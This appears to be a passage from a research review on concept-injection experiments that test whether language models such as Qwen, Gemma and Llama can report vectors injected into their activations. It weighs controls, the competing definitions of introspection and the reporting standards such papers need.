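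Questions without a clear answer make a more sensitive control. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues included six, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and the probability of "yes" averaged about 50 per cent across them. With the document about introspection, the probability of "yes" on the injection question rose from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent, a shift of about 4.4 in log-odds. The same shift would take a question from 50 to 99 per cent, but on average these six moved by at most 8 percentage points. This is good evidence against a general shift towards "yes" in Qwen, unless the model had a firm answer to each question and only the average was near 50. The evidence is less clear for four questions that invite common mistakes, such as whether snakes have eyelids, which moved by up to 25.8 points and, with several prompts, by more than the injection question did.

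Macar and colleagues looked inside Gemma for the cause of the "yes". If one direction in the activations produced it, adding a vector and adding its opposite could not both lead to detection. For pairs of easily detected words, they injected the difference between the two words' vectors and, separately, the opposite of that difference. Both led to detection in 23.3 per cent of pairs. They also identified 200 internal features that most strongly promote the answer "No" and become less active after an injection. Restoring these features to their normal activity reduced detection from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent.

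This shows that detection involves more than a push towards "yes". But the strongest of these features also responds to ordinary sentences in which someone says no, so suppressing it might change answers to other questions. A reported detection rate also depends on how readily a model claims to have internal states. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusal, detection at strength 2 rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent.

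A model that has already answered yes may name the concept without having recognised anything, because a vector for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely. Hahami and colleagues credit this objection to Morris and Plunkett, who call the problem causal bypassing. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reduced the problem by removing the vector before the question and asking the model for the concept's number in a shuffled list of nine. At one of the last layers, the model's preferred answers contained up to 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, compared with 3.17 bits for perfect identification.

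Some of the individual successes are less impressive than they look. With the document about introspection, Qwen chose "programming" 99.7 per cent of the time when it was the injected concept, but it also chose it 43 per cent of the time overall. The prompts that gave the most information about the concept were also not the ones that gave the best detection. Lederman and Mahowald, who repeated concept injection in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, argue that such results show that the effects of an injection persist, not that the model recognises them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this.

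The remaining disagreement is about the definition of introspection. Lindsey requires a report to be accurate and to depend on the internal state it describes, and that dependence must not run through the model's own written output. He also requires the model to represent that it is in that state, but says he didn't demonstrate this directly. Singh and colleagues require something similar and found that models couldn't reliably distinguish an injection from a matching change to the text. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues claim only that a model can report an intervention.

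The choice of definition affects how to interpret the sentence test. A general shift towards "yes" wouldn't help a model identify which of ten sentences received the injection, so Llama's 88 per cent success rate is evidence that it used information about the change. But Hahami and colleagues also found that after an injection at layer 2, every attention head in the next layer attended more to the affected sentence. The model may simply have picked the sentence that received the most attention. That would meet the weaker definition but not necessarily the stronger one, and a higher success rate on the same test wouldn't show whether the model met the stronger one.

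### What a paper should report

For others to compare its concept vectors, a paper should include:

- the exact version of the model, its numerical precision, the quantisation library if there is one, and whether that library also rounds activations
- every text or prompt on both sides of the contrast, and for generated texts the decoding settings, the seeds and the number of distinct texts
- the layer, the total number of layers, whether numbering starts at 0, and the token position
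- the formula, the reference that was subtracted, any scaling, the regularisation of a probe and the rule for the sign of a principal component
- the mean and spread of the vector lengths, and the mean activation length at the same layer
- the self-agreement of each vector, from two samples with no texts in common
- for steering, the layers and tokens at which the vector is added, and the relative push as well as the strength
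- for behavioural tests, the full prompt, the scoring rule, the number of trials, and the results without steering and on control questions, as scores as well as written answers
- results for every layer, strength and prompt tested, including those that didn't work
- the vectors themselves and the code that produced them, so that others can apply a different measure.
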